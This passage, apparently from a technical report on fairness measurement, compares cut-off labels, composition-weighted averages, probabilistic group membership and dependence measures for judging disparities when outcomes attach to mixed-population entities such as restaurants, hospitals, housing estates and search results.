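2. Lay several grids over the city, so that the result doesn't depend on one set of boundaries. The tests used 40, with cells from 50 metres to 1 km wide.
3. On each grid, keep the eight cells where the person stopped on the most days.
4. List every combination of cells that at least one person visits regularly.
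5. Use a spatial scan test to check whether the people who share a combination get different decisions from everyone else, beyond what chance would produce.

Lettich and colleagues had no suitable real data, so they simulated 100,000 people moving around Atlanta for 10 days and then altered the decisions for chosen groups. In the standard test, 400 people had stopped in the same two places, and their rate of favourable decisions differed from everyone else's by 40 percentage points. The method detected unfairness in 99.8% of 1,000 such datasets. In those datasets, it flagged 93% of the affected people on average, but only 19% of the people it flagged were affected. Finer grids flagged fewer people by mistake but generally missed more of those affected.

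Smaller gaps were harder to find. At 20 points, the size of the gap in the bank example, the method detected unfairness in 45% of the datasets. All of the test datasets contained unfairness, so the tests could not measure how often the method raises false alarms.

The method audits decisions about people, and nobody has tested it on restaurants. An analyst would have to reverse the links to list everyone who regularly stops at a given restaurant, and would need to know each person's group. Some settings would also need to change. Keeping only eight cells per person makes sense for finding homes, workplaces and gyms, but it would drop most occasional diners, who may be the bulk of a restaurant's trade. The 10-minute minimum would miss many takeaway customers, and even a 50-metre cell can contain several restaurants.

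### The privacy cost of visit data

The bank example also shows why visit data are sensitive. Weekly visits to a place of worship and a discount supermarket suggest a person's religion and income. Saxena and colleagues list race, national origin and gender among the characteristics that correlate with location. Removing names gives little protection, because a phone's overnight location is usually its owner's home. A department that collected these data to protect a minority would also hold a record of where members of that minority live and pray.

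To estimate a composition, the department needs only the number of visitors to each restaurant from each home district. It can ask the data company for those totals instead of the traces, although the company will still hold the traces. Withholding very small counts protects people further, but it removes the most information about small restaurants and about districts that few visitors come from.

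Asking diners directly avoids tracking them. If P makes up half of a restaurant's diners, a random sample of 200 who agree to answer gives a margin of error of about 6 points. Surveying every restaurant would be expensive, but a department could survey a few dozen and use the answers to check the catchment model or phone data it relies on for the rest.

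## Sorting organisations into groups by a cut-off

Once a health department has estimated that a restaurant's diners are 60% P and 40% Q, the easiest way to use the estimate is to throw most of it away. An analyst picks a value, usually 50%, labels each restaurant above it a P restaurant and puts the rest in a second group. This *cut-off label* gives every restaurant the single group that the standard definitions need. If s is P's share of the diners and c is the cut-off, demographic parity for waiting times becomes

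E[T | s > c] = E[T | s ≤ c]

and equal opportunity makes the same comparison among restaurants where the inspection finds a critical violation.

An official can apply the shortcut with one number per restaurant, and an owner can check the result. It works with most fairness software unchanged, because that software takes a column of group labels. When a restaurant is far from the cut-off, its label also stays correct despite large errors in the estimate. A restaurant that is 85% P is still estimated above 50% if the estimate is 30 points too low.

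Small errors can mislabel restaurants near the cut-off. If census data put P's share at 52%, with a margin of error of 9 points at the 90% confidence level, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true share is below 50% and the label is wrong. Even correct labels don't show how far a restaurant is from the cut-off. The subgroups of towns that Kearns and colleagues formed have the same limitation. Work on Chicago's inspections lost similar detail when it reduced several groups of inspectors to two.

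### Ownership and enrolment

US small-business lending rules use a cut-off for measurement. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to collect data on credit applications, partly to help enforce fair lending laws (Silver, 2026, *NCRC Analysis of the CFPB's Section 1071 Rule of 2026*). A business counts as minority-owned if members of racial or ethnic minorities hold more than 50% of its ownership or control and receive more than 50% of its profit or loss. Women-owned businesses are defined in the same way.

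If a Black woman and a White man share a business equally in every respect, it is neither minority-owned nor women-owned. A firm that is 30% Black-owned, 30% Hispanic-owned and 40% White-owned counts as minority-owned if profits are split in proportion to ownership, as does a firm that is entirely Black-owned. Data collected under the Act also include the race, sex and ethnicity of the principal owners, so an analyst can compare the owners of firms that have the same label.

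Lenders don't have to start collecting these data until 2028 or reporting them until 2029, under a narrower rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued on 1 May 2026 (*CFPB Finalizes Narrowed Small-Business Lending Data Rule*, 2026). The rule now applies only to lenders that make at least 1,000 covered loans a year, up from 100. The Bureau estimates that these lenders still account for 92% to 93% of small-business loan volume (FBT Gibbons, *CFPB narrows section 1071 rule reshaping coverage for small business lenders*). But they won't have to report prices or reasons for denial (CU Times, *CFPB scales back small business lending rule easing burden on credit unions*, 2026). Analysts will therefore be able to use these data to compare approval rates for minority-owned and other firms, but not the prices that approved firms pay.

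Some federal grants for US colleges depend on a cut-off for the share of students from particular groups. A college can qualify as Hispanic-serving if at least 25% of its undergraduates are Hispanic, as predominantly Black if at least 40% are Black, and as serving Asian American and Pacific Islander students if at least 10% belong to those groups. The grants have further conditions, such as enrolling many students with financial need. Because these cut-offs are below 50%, a college can pass several at once. Historically Black colleges qualify by their history instead, so they keep the label even if their enrolment changes.

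These labels are a poor guide to where Hispanic students are enrolled. A university with 40,000 undergraduates, 24% of them Hispanic, misses the cut-off with 9,600 Hispanic students, while a college with 1,000 undergraduates meets it with 300. A comparison of funding between Hispanic-serving and other colleges would count those 9,600 students in the second group.

The enrolment cut-offs are also legally contested. In July 2025 the US Justice Department told Congress that it considered the Hispanic-serving programme unconstitutional and would not defend it in court. In September 2025 the Education Department said it would stop about $350 million in discretionary grants to colleges that qualify by enrolment share. The cut-offs are set by statute, so that decision withheld money but did not change which colleges meet them.

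### The Danish housing law

Denmark uses a cut-off to help decide which neighbourhoods must give up much of their public housing. MiGAZIN's *Dänemarks „Ghetto-Gesetz“* (2026) describes the rule, which dates from 2018. A housing area with at least 1,000 residents counts as disadvantaged if it meets two of four criteria on unemployment, income, education and crime. A disadvantaged area becomes a "parallel society" if more than 50% of its residents are immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants. After five years in a row as a "parallel society", it becomes a "transformation area". The housing association must then sell, demolish or convert flats so that family public housing makes up at most 40% of the homes by 2030.

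The law defines "Western" countries as the EU members, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few small or neighbouring European states. All other countries are non-Western, so residents with roots in Turkey, Pakistan and Japan all count towards the same 50% cut-off. People born in Denmark also count if neither parent was a Danish national born there.

Tenants in two transformation areas went to court. In Slagelse they challenged the termination of their leases, and in Copenhagen they challenged the minister's approval of the plan for their neighbourhood (EU Law Analysis, 2026). The Danish court asked the EU's top court whether the law discriminates by ethnic origin. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-417/23* (2025) summarises the reply, which left the decision to the Danish court but explained what to compare.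 The Danish court should compare residents of transformation areas with residents of areas that have similar social problems but an immigrant share of 50% or less. If the first group runs a greater risk of losing their homes, that can count as less favourable treatment.

The result applies to everyone who lives in the area, as it did with CHEZ's electricity meters. A tenant with Danish-born parents in a transformation area faces the risk, while a tenant with Turkish parents in an equally poor area at 45% does not.

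The harder legal question was whether "non-Western" is an ethnic category. The Court of Justice said that country of birth alone cannot establish a person's ethnic group, which helps the Danish government, but it also supported the tenants' case by saying that a criterion can be tied to ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic groups. If the Danish court found only indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral rule that puts some ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage, it would have to decide whether the rule was justified. One test was whether a law that exempts areas differing only in their residents' origins promotes social cohesion consistently.

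Denmark's Supreme Court ruled on a related case on 23 November 2026. In Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør, the housing association Boliggården had ended more than 90 leases to keep the estate from becoming a transformation area. The court held that the criterion is neutral and does not measure ethnic origin, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*. Even aiming to bring the non-Western share down to 50% would therefore not have been direct discrimination. The court also found no basis in the evidence for indirect discrimination, as B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026) reports. The tenants' lawyer, Eddie Khawaja, objected that the court had looked more at the law's wording than at how it worked in practice.

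Nøjsomhed left the government's list in December 2021 because its population had fallen below 1,000, The Local reports. An estate with 1,010 residents can leave the list the same way by losing 11 of them, regardless of their origins or how many of the remaining residents are out of work. When a cut-off has serious consequences, the people subject to it are likely to try to influence the number being measured.

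The official lists of 1 December 2026 contain four parallel societies, down from 29 in 2018, and six disadvantaged areas, down from 43, according to The Copenhagen Star's *Number of parallel societies in Denmark continues to decline* (2026). The fall does not by itself show that life on the estates improved, since some may have left the lists the way Nøjsomhed did. It also makes the EU court's comparison harder, because only two disadvantaged areas below the 50% line remain to compare with those above it, down from 14 in 2018.

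### Medicare's five bands

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, makes milder use of the mix of patients a hospital serves. Its Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program cuts payments by up to 3% to hospitals whose patients are readmitted within 30 days more often than expected. The expected rate takes account of patients' age and illnesses but not their poverty. Hospitals with many poor patients complained that they were being penalised for problems outside the hospital, such as unstable housing.

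Since October 2018, Medicare has sorted hospitals into five bands of about equal size, based on the share of their Medicare patients who also qualify for full benefits from Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. It compares each hospital with the median of its own band. For example, a hospital with 3% more readmissions than expected would have paid a penalty under the old rule. It now pays nothing if the median hospital in its band has 4% more than expected, but pays a larger penalty than before if the median hospital has 2% fewer.

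The label here changes the median a hospital is compared with, but whether the hospital pays still depends on its own results. Five bands also preserve more information about the mix of patients than two would. But two hospitals with almost the same share of poor patients can still face different medians if a boundary falls between them.

The banding shifted penalties in the intended direction, but only by a small amount compared with the programme's total of more than $500 million a year. In *Association of Stratification by Dual Enrollment Status With Financial Penalties in the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2019), Joynt Maddox and colleagues estimated that, among 3,049 hospitals, total penalties fell by about $22.4 million for the fifth with the most low-income patients and rose by about $12.3 million for the fifth with the fewest.

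These figures describe penalties, so they can't settle the main objection to banding. Hospitals in the poorest band may have more readmissions because their patients go home to harder conditions, because the hospitals give worse care, or for both reasons. A separate standard is fair to the hospitals to the extent that home conditions are the cause, but it also excuses any worse care, which harms poor patients.

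### Moving the cut-off

The Danish and college rules need a cut-off because an estate either has the obligation or doesn't. An analyst measuring a gap doesn't need one, and the choice of cut-off can determine the result. In the invented city with four restaurants, P's share of the diners is 90% at A, 60% at B, 40% at C and 10% at D, and the waits are 20, 10, 30 and 10 days respectively.

| Cut-off | P restaurants | Their average wait | Other restaurants | Their average wait |
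|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | A, B, C | 20 days | D | 10 days |
| 50% | A, B | 15 days | C, D | 20 days |
| 70% | A | 20 days | B, C, D | 16.7 days |

For the same schedule and the same diners, the choice of cut-off changes which group the schedule seems to favour. It seems to favour P by 5 days at a cut-off of 50%, but the others by 3.3 days at 70% and by 10 days at 25%.

The reversal between the 50% and 70% cut-offs comes entirely from restaurant B, whose short wait improves the average of whichever group contains it. Under the 70% cut-off, B counts as "other" although most of its diners belong to P. 1,100 of P's 2,000 diners then eat at "other" restaurants and only 900 at the P restaurant, so the comparison is a poor measure of how long P's diners wait.

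An average over the diners, which the next section explains, gives 18.5 days for P and 16.5 for Q. The 50% cut-off, which most people would choose by default, wrongly shows Q waiting longer. In a city with thousands of restaurants, no single one affects the result as much as B does here, but the gap can still reverse if many restaurants fall between two plausible cut-offs and have unusual waits. An analyst can check for this by repeating the calculation at several cut-offs. If the sign of the gap changes, the labels can't show which group is worse off.

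### Letting the data choose the groups

Another response is to search for the cut-off that exposes the largest disparity. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, developed such a method for skin tone, which also varies continuously. For a chosen number of groups K, it looks for the boundaries that maximise

V = Σₖ πₖ(rₖ − r)²

Here πₖ is the share of cases in group k, rₖ is that group's rate of favourable outcomes and r is the overall rate. V is the variance of the disparity between groups, so it is large when big groups have rates far from the average. With two groups, one of which contains a share π of the cases, it simplifies to

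V = π(1 − π)(r₁ − r₀)²

The factor π(1 − π) is largest when the groups are equal in size, which stops the search from isolating a handful of unusual cases. A small group therefore needs a much larger gap to reach the same V. A 20-point gap between two equal groups gives V = 0.01, while a group that makes up 5% of the cases needs a gap of about 46 points to reach that value.

Shilova and colleagues search by dividing the range of skin tones into many narrow intervals, calculating the outcome rate for every possible run of neighbouring intervals, and trying every way of combining the runs into K groups. A quicker version clusters intervals with similar rates, but it guarantees unbroken groups only if the rate rises or falls steadily along the scale. The four restaurants' waits do not rise or fall steadily with P's share, so clustering them by wait would put B with D and A with C, and no cut-off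 on P's share could describe those groups.

Shilova and colleagues ran their main test on 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, using a model that predicts whether human annotators had labelled a face "attractive". They knew this label was biased and chose it for illustration. Earlier work had divided light from dark skin at 60 on a lightness scale from 0 to 100. With that default cut-off, both groups had rates close to the average, and an analyst could have concluded that the model did not discriminate. With the different cut-off their search found, the results showed a clear disadvantage for darker skin.

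A test with four groups, which also used how red or yellow the skin was, gave a similar result. One default group had a rate close to the average, but the corresponding group from the search had a rate about 20 points below the average.

Better groups also helped to correct the model. Shilova and colleagues adjusted the model's scores group by group and measured how strongly its predictions depended on skin tone, with 0 meaning not at all. This measure fell from 0.126 to 0.039 with the better groups, but only to 0.095 with the six standard skin types that dermatologists use. Accuracy dropped from 79.3% to about 78% in both cases.

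A restaurant's composition could replace skin tone with little change to the method. With two groups, the composition is a single number, P's share. With three, two shares are enough because all three sum to one, and the method can handle two dimensions. But the result is still a set of cut-offs, so restaurants on either side of a boundary count as opposites. The user must also choose K, which Shilova and colleagues leave to future work. V can't guide that choice because splitting a group never lowers V.

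For the four restaurants, average waits can replace the rates in the formula. V is then 18.75 at a cut-off of 25%, 6.25 at 50% and 2.1 at 70%. The search would choose 25% and report that P restaurants wait 10 days longer on average, although the second group contains only restaurant D.

That 10-day gap is not evidence of unfairness, because at least one of the three cut-offs would show a gap of 10 days or more no matter how the department assigned the same four waits to the restaurants. If it had assigned them at random and the cut-off had been fixed at 50% in advance, only a third of the possible arrangements would show a gap that large. Searching for the biggest gap and then testing it on the same data, without accounting for the search, makes chance differences look like discrimination.

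Shilova and colleagues partly guard against this. They applied the groups from CelebA to 26,906 faces from another collection, FFHQ, and the disparity persisted. They also repeated the search on FFHQ. With two groups, the old and new boundaries agreed on whether two faces belonged together for 94.5% of pairs. FFHQ has no "attractive" labels, so these checks tested the same model's predictions for new faces, not human judgements. The confidence intervals for CelebA use the same photographs as the search and do not account for the search itself. That probably matters little with more than 80,000 photographs and only a few groups, but it is a much greater concern for a city with 300 restaurants.

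A department could choose the cut-offs using half of its restaurants and measure the gap in the other half. If it has too few restaurants to split, it should choose one cut-off before looking at the waits and publish the results for several other cut-offs as well.

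## Weighting outcomes by the people served

A health department doesn't need a cut-off if it stops assigning each restaurant to one group. At restaurant B, 600 of the 1,000 diners belong to P and 400 to Q, so B's wait can count 600 times towards P's average and 400 times towards Q's. This gives a *composition-weighted average*, which is a group's average outcome with each entity counted by the number of that group's members it serves:

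group's average = Σ nxT / Σ nx

Here n is the number of people an entity serves, x is the group's share of them, T is the outcome, and Σ means adding up over all the entities. For the four restaurants, the sums are:

| Restaurant | Wait (days) | P diners | P's total days | Q diners | Q's total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 900 | 18,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| B | 10 | 600 | 6,000 | 400 | 4,000 |
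| C | 30 | 400 | 12,000 | 600 | 18,000 |
| D | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Total | | 2,000 | 37,000 | 2,000 | 33,000 |
| Average | | | 18.5 | | 16.5 |

P's diners wait two days longer than Q's on average. The 50% cut-off showed the opposite because it counted B's short wait only toward P and C's long wait only toward Q, although 400 of Q's diners eat at B and 400 of P's eat at C.

The formula works for any number of groups. A restaurant with 1,000 diners who are 50% White, 30% Black and 20% Hispanic adds 500 people to the White average, 300 to the Black average and 200 to the Hispanic average. To measure equal opportunity, the analyst includes only restaurants where the inspection finds a critical violation. If those were A and D, P's average wait would be 19 days and Q's 11, a much larger gap than the gap across all restaurants.

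### Counting diners instead of restaurants

An analyst who doesn't know how busy each restaurant is may leave n out of the formula, and so treat them all as equally busy. Suppose B actually has 4,000 diners, in the same proportions as before. The averages fall to 14.5 days for P and 14.1 for Q, so the gap shrinks from 2 days to 0.4. B's short wait lowers both averages, but it lowers P's more because B now serves 63% of P's diners and only 50% of Q's. With 10,000 diners at B, the gap would almost vanish. The formula without n would give a gap of two days in every case.

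Rough figures for n, such as the number of seats, are therefore better than none. The analyst can also repeat the calculation with higher and lower figures for the busiest restaurants, since those restaurants affect the result most.

### From a difference between places to a gap between people

With two groups, a short derivation shows what determines the size of the gap. Let x be P's share at a restaurant and m be P's share of all diners in the city, and take every average over diners. The covariance of x and T is

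Cov(x, T) = average of xT − m × average of T

and it is positive when restaurants with more P diners tend to wait longer. P's average wait is the average of xT divided by m, so it exceeds the city's average by Cov(x, T)/m. The same steps for Q, whose share is 1 − x, put its average below the city's by Cov(x, T)/(1 − m). Adding the two distances gives

gap = Cov(x, T) / (m(1 − m))

In the original example, with 1,000 diners at each restaurant, the covariance and m are both 0.5. P's average is therefore one day above the city's 17.5 days, and Q's is one day below.

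The slope of a regression of T on x is Cov(x, T)/Var(x), where Var(x) is the variance of P's share. The gap can therefore also be written as

gap = slope × Var(x) / (m(1 − m))

In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) prove the same identity for people whose race is known only as a probability. For the four restaurants, the slope is 5.9, so the best-fitting straight line predicts a wait 5.9 days longer at a restaurant with only P diners than at one with none. The second factor is 0.34, and 5.9 × 0.34 = 2.0 days.

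Sociologists use that second factor as an index of segregation, under names such as the correlation ratio and eta squared. It is 0 when every restaurant has the same mix of diners and 1 when no restaurant serves both groups. It also equals the P share of diners at the average P diner's restaurant minus the P share at the average Q diner's. Here those shares are 67% and 33%, so the factor is 0.34, and the gap between the two groups is 34% of the difference between an all-P and an all-Q restaurant.

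A steep difference between places can therefore produce a small gap between people. In a hypothetical city with equally busy restaurants, diners are 60% P at half of the restaurants, which wait 20 days, and 40% P at the other half, which wait 10 days. The slope is 50 days and a 50% cut-off gives a gap of 10 days, but the segregation index is only 0.04. P's diners wait 16 days on average and Q's wait 14, because many members of each group eat at each kind of restaurant.

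The two-day gap correctly describes how the diners fare, but it would be a poor defence of a department that deliberately put the 60% restaurants last. If the city became more segregated and the department kept favouring restaurants with fewer P diners, the gap would grow. Reporting the slope and the segregation index alongside the gap shows whether a small gap comes from an even schedule or a mixed city.

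Waits can differ widely between places even when the gap is zero. If the waits at A, B, C and D were 10, 30, 30 and 10 days, P and Q would both wait 20 days on average, but the two most mixed restaurants would wait three times as long as the others.

### When the average is exact

The composition-weighted average gives the true gap between people if everyone at an entity gets the same outcome and the analyst has accurate figures for each entity's composition and the number of people it serves. Inspection dates meet the first condition, since all of a restaurant's diners face the same wait for an inspection. Hospital waiting times may not meet it, since patients at the same hospital can wait different lengths of time.

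Suppose two hospitals treat 1,000 patients each, all from group P or group Q. At the first, 80% of patients belong to P and the average wait is 40 minutes. At the second, 20% belong to P and the average wait is 20 minutes. Weighting each hospital's average wait by the number of patients it treats from each group gives 36 minutes for P and 24 for Q. But if P's patients wait 30 minutes at the first hospital and Q's wait 80, while everyone waits 20 minutes at the second, the true averages are 28 minutes for P and 32 for Q. Q's longer wait can't be detected from the hospitals' overall averages.

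Concluding from those averages that P's patients wait longer would be an *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of inferring how individuals fare from figures for the places where they live or go. The same problem would affect restaurants if the department measured food poisoning instead of waiting time, because diners differ in what they order and how vulnerable they are.

The second condition fails when the composition comes from too large an area. Suppose A and B share one census area and C and D share another. The analyst would assign A and B a P share of 75% each, and C and D a share of 25% each. The estimated averages would be 16.25 days for P and 18.75 for Q, so the two-day gap against P would become a 2.5-day gap against Q. The error arises because A and B are assigned the same P share, although most of P's diners in the first area eat at A, where the wait is longer. If one area covered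 the whole city, the estimated gap would be zero under any schedule.

Singh and colleagues calculated a version of this average for Chicago, weighting each inspection by the racial shares of the surrounding block group's population but not by the number of diners. They found essentially no gap by race, and suggested that the areas they used might be too large or that their method of linking restaurants to residents might be inadequate.

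If a department surveys diners at a few dozen restaurants, it can use the answers to correct the estimated compositions of the other restaurants' diners. For race probabilities, Elzayn and colleagues similarly recommend regressing people's actual race on the estimated probability where both are available, then using the regression's predictions for everyone else. For example, a survey might show that diners are 32% P at restaurants in areas that are 20% P, and 68% P at restaurants in areas that are 80% P. A straight line through these points would put P's share at 44% for an unsurveyed restaurant in an area that is 40% P.

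### The same formula for people of unknown race

Lenders in the United States are often barred from asking applicants their race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) describe how such estimates supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and how critics found that the method seemed to exaggerate racial gaps. They compare two ways of using the probabilities. One assigns a person to a race if their probability of belonging to it passes a cut-off. The other counts someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group a as 0.7 of a member of a and 0.3 of a member of b. This second method is the composition-weighted average, with probabilities in place of group shares.

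In one example, two neighbourhoods have 100 loan applicants each. The rich one is 70% group a and the poor one is 70% group b. If the bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the approval rate is 70% for group a and 30% for group b. A 50% cut-off overstates this 40-point gap as 100 points, while weighting gives exactly 40.

In a second example, the bank favours group b within each neighbourhood:

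| Neighbourhood | Applicants from a | Approval rate | Applicants from b | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 70 | 70% | 30 | 80% |
| Poor | 30 | 20% | 70 | 30% |

The true gap is now 10 points in favour of a. The cut-off gives a gap of 46 points and weighting gives 18. Weighting overstates the gap because it treats both groups as having the same approval rate within each neighbourhood, when b's rate is higher. If the bank favoured a within neighbourhoods, weighting would understate the gap.

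Chen and colleagues show that this is the only source of error in the weighted estimate when the probabilities are right. For group u, the estimated average differs from the true one by

−E[Cov(member of u, Y | Z)] / Pr(member of u)

where Y is the outcome, Z is the information used to estimate race, and the covariance compares members of u with other people who have the same Z. For inspections, Z is the restaurant and Y is its wait. Everyone with the same Z has the same Y, so the covariance is zero. A formula that can mislead a lending regulator is therefore exact for inspection dates, provided that the compositions are right.

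Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011–12, in which applicants had reported their race. The cut-off overstated the true racial gaps in approval, and the weighted estimate understated them. According to *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), weighting will often understate a disparity, and the condition for avoiding this is probably not realistic in many settings. For example, a manager who reads job applications on paper may not know an applicant's race but may still react to racial cues in a name.

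When the weighted gap is wrong, the regression slope can help to bracket the truth. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the true gap lies between the two if both of these conditions hold on average:

- Among people with the same estimated probability of belonging to P, those who do belong to P have higher outcomes.
- Among people who belong to the same group, those with a higher estimated probability of belonging to P have higher outcomes.

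The hospitals in the earlier example meet the second condition but fail the first, because P's patients wait less than Q's at the same hospital. The weighted gap is 12 minutes and the slope is 33, while the true gap is minus 4. Both estimates are too high, so the true gap doesn't lie between them.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) applied this method to about 148 million US tax returns, estimating race from taxpayers' names and census block groups. They found that the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for others, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. To test the two conditions, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that include race. Both conditions held, with the weighted estimate too low and the slope too high.

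The ratio of the two bounds, about 0.6, is again the segregation index, which here measures how well names and addresses separate Black taxpayers from others. Less informative data would lower the ratio and widen the range. Dropping the two conditions would widen it much further. The researchers report that a method allowing every possibility consistent with the data could not even establish which group faced more audits.

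### Search results that belong to several groups

Researchers who study search engines and recommendation lists have a similar problem when one item represents several groups. They measure *exposure*, the attention that users pay to an item, which falls further down the list. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, give each item a set of group shares that sum to one. A group's exposure is then

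Σ attention × group's share

and the researchers compare it with a target, often the group's average share of the listed items. The equivalent calculation for the four restaurants is that P makes up 50% of the diners but bears 53% of all the waiting (37,000 of 70,000 diner-days).

Fractional shares are less reliable when they represent uncertainty about an item's group. If half the diners at each of ten restaurants are women, then half of all their diners are women, but ten job candidates who each have a 50% chance of being a woman might include anywhere from none to ten women. Uncertain shares also bring back the error that Chen and colleagues identified. If a CV search engine ranks women below men with equally ambiguous names, splitting each candidate's exposure evenly between men and women will hide the disparity.

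The result depends on the assumed pattern of attention, just as the restaurant gap depends on how many people eat at B. In three simulated audits, covering a CV search engine, a dating service and Google search, Sapiezynski and colleagues found that the same ranking could look biased for or against a group depending on how quickly attention fell down the list. They criticise a common formula in which attention falls with the logarithm of the rank, because in a list of 1,000 results the last ten together would count as much as the first result.

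Many ranking measures can't use fractional shares. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, found that measures based on the ratio of two groups' exposure require each item to belong wholly to one of two groups, and can approach infinity when one group has few items in the list. For a single ranking, they recommend attention-weighted rank fairness, their name for a measure that Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced. *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness* (2022) also accepts fractional membership, both for mixed items and for items whose group is uncertain. Some newer work still leaves mixed items out. *What's in a Query* (2025) assumes each individual belongs to exactly one group, and *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) divides items into groups that don't overlap.

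The Fair Ranking Track at TREC, a series of shared tests for search systems, used fractional membership on a large scale. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 edition, in which systems had to list Wikipedia articles for volunteer editors to improve. The lists had to give fair exposure to different regions, genders and other categories. An article about two regions counted half towards each.

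Articles also had shares based on where their sources came from, which closely resemble the shares of different groups among a restaurant's diners. One article had 134 sources, of which 50 were North American, 40 Northern European, 2 Western Asian and 42 of unknown origin. The organisers kept "unknown" as a separate category, and a department could do the same for diners who decline to answer a survey.

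Ekstrand and colleagues combined several attributes by treating them as independent and multiplying their shares, which produced more than 11 million combinations. If half of a restaurant's diners are Black and half are women, multiplying gives a 25% share for Black women. But if the diners are Black women and White men in equal numbers, the correct share is 50%. An analyst who wants an average wait for Black women therefore needs to measure their share directly.

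## Using the full demographic mix as the protected attribute

Composition-weighted averages miss some patterns. When the waits at A, B, C and D are 10, 30, 30 and 10 days, for example, P and Q have the same average wait, but the mixed restaurants wait longest. An analyst can detect this by treating the composition itself as the protected attribute and checking whether waits depend on it. The composition is P's share x when there are two groups, and a list of shares such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) when there are more. Restaurants where P's share is 49% and 51% then count as nearly alike.

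### Full independence and mean parity

*Full independence* requires the whole distribution of waits to be the same at every composition. Agarwal, Dudik and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, define parity for numerical predictions this way. *Mean parity* requires only that the average be the same:

E[T | x] is the same for every x

Independence implies mean parity, but not the reverse. Suppose a city's restaurants are all equally busy, and half have 80% P diners while the other half have 20%. Half of the 80% restaurants wait 5 days and half wait 35, while all the 20% restaurants wait 20 days. Mean parity holds, because the average wait is 20 days at both compositions. But if the longest acceptable wait is 30 days, 40% of P's diners wait too long and only 10% of Q's do. A department that cares about the limit can still use mean parity by setting T to 1 when a wait exceeds 30 days and 0 otherwise.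 Mean parity then fails, because the average of T is 50% at the 80% restaurants and 0% at the 20% restaurants.

Independence can also be too strict a requirement. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, give the example of job recommendations. An advertiser might want every demographic profile to see similar salaries on average, but people differ in how far they will commute or how much flexibility they need. Forcing the whole distribution of recommendations to match across profiles could make the recommendations less useful to everyone.

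Both are versions of demographic parity, and both become versions of equal opportunity if the analyst looks only at restaurants with critical violations.

### What mean parity guarantees

If every average is taken over diners, mean parity makes the composition-weighted averages equal. P's average wait is E[xT] / E[x]. Among diners at restaurants with the same x, the average of xT is x × E[T | x]. Under mean parity E[T | x] is a constant c, so P's average is

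E[x × c] / E[x] = c

The same steps give c for Q, whose share is 1 − x, and for every group when there are more than two. The reverse is not true, as the waits of 10, 30, 30 and 10 days show. With two groups, equal averages require only that the best-fitting straight line through the waits be flat, which it can be even when the waits rise and then fall.

The guarantee also fails if the analyst averages over restaurants instead of diners. Suppose there are two restaurants at each composition:

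| P's share | Diners | Wait (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 10 |
| 80% | 900 | 30 |
| 20% | 900 | 10 |
| 20% | 100 | 30 |

Restaurants with either demographic mix wait 20 days on average, so mean parity seems to hold. But P's diners wait 24.8 days on average and Q's wait 15.2, because the late restaurant is the busy one where most diners belong to P.

### Ways to measure dependence

Exact parity is rare, so researchers measure how far outcomes are from it. Most study a model's predictions, but the same formulas work for waiting times.

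Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, wanted to cover attributes such as mixed ethnic groups without the effects of a threshold. They use the *maximal correlation*, the highest correlation that any transformation of the two variables can produce:

HGR(x, T) = max over f and g of corr(f(x), g(T))

Rényi maximal correlation runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only under full independence. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) recommends it because ordinary correlation can miss some kinds of dependence. For restaurants with waits of 10, 30, 30 and 10 days, the ordinary correlation between demographic mix and wait is 0. Applying a function f to the mix that is high for mixed restaurants and low for the others raises the correlation to 1.

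This flexibility makes the measure hard to estimate. If no two restaurants have the same composition, f can match each composition to that restaurant's wait, and the correlation is 1 for any schedule with unequal waits. Mary and colleagues therefore train models with an upper bound that is easier to calculate. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) object in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness* that a model with a smaller upper bound than another doesn't necessarily make predictions that depend less on the attribute. Maximal correlation also has no units, so a health department can't convert a value of 0.4 into a difference in days.

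Jiang and colleagues' own measure is in days. *Generalised demographic parity* is the average distance between the mean wait at each composition and the overall mean:

GDP = E[ |E[T | x] − E[T]| ]

This approach is intended for region-level data, where privacy rules hide individuals' attributes and only each neighbourhood's group shares are available. If everyone at a restaurant belongs to one of two groups, generalized demographic parity (GDP) equals 2p(1 − p) times the gap between the groups, where p is one group's share of the diners. GDP is half the gap when the groups are equal in size, but less than a tenth of the gap when one group makes up 5% of the diners.

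To estimate E[T | x], Jiang and colleagues compare sorting cases into bins with a smoother method that gives more weight to cases whose composition is closer to x. They prove that the smoother method's error shrinks faster as data accumulate. They also trained models to predict which of about 4,200 squares in the Houston area, each roughly 1 km wide, had a high income, with the White share as the protected attribute. Reducing that share to two categories worsened the trade-off between accuracy and parity. But they judged every method by the smoothed GDP, the same measure their preferred method was trained to reduce.

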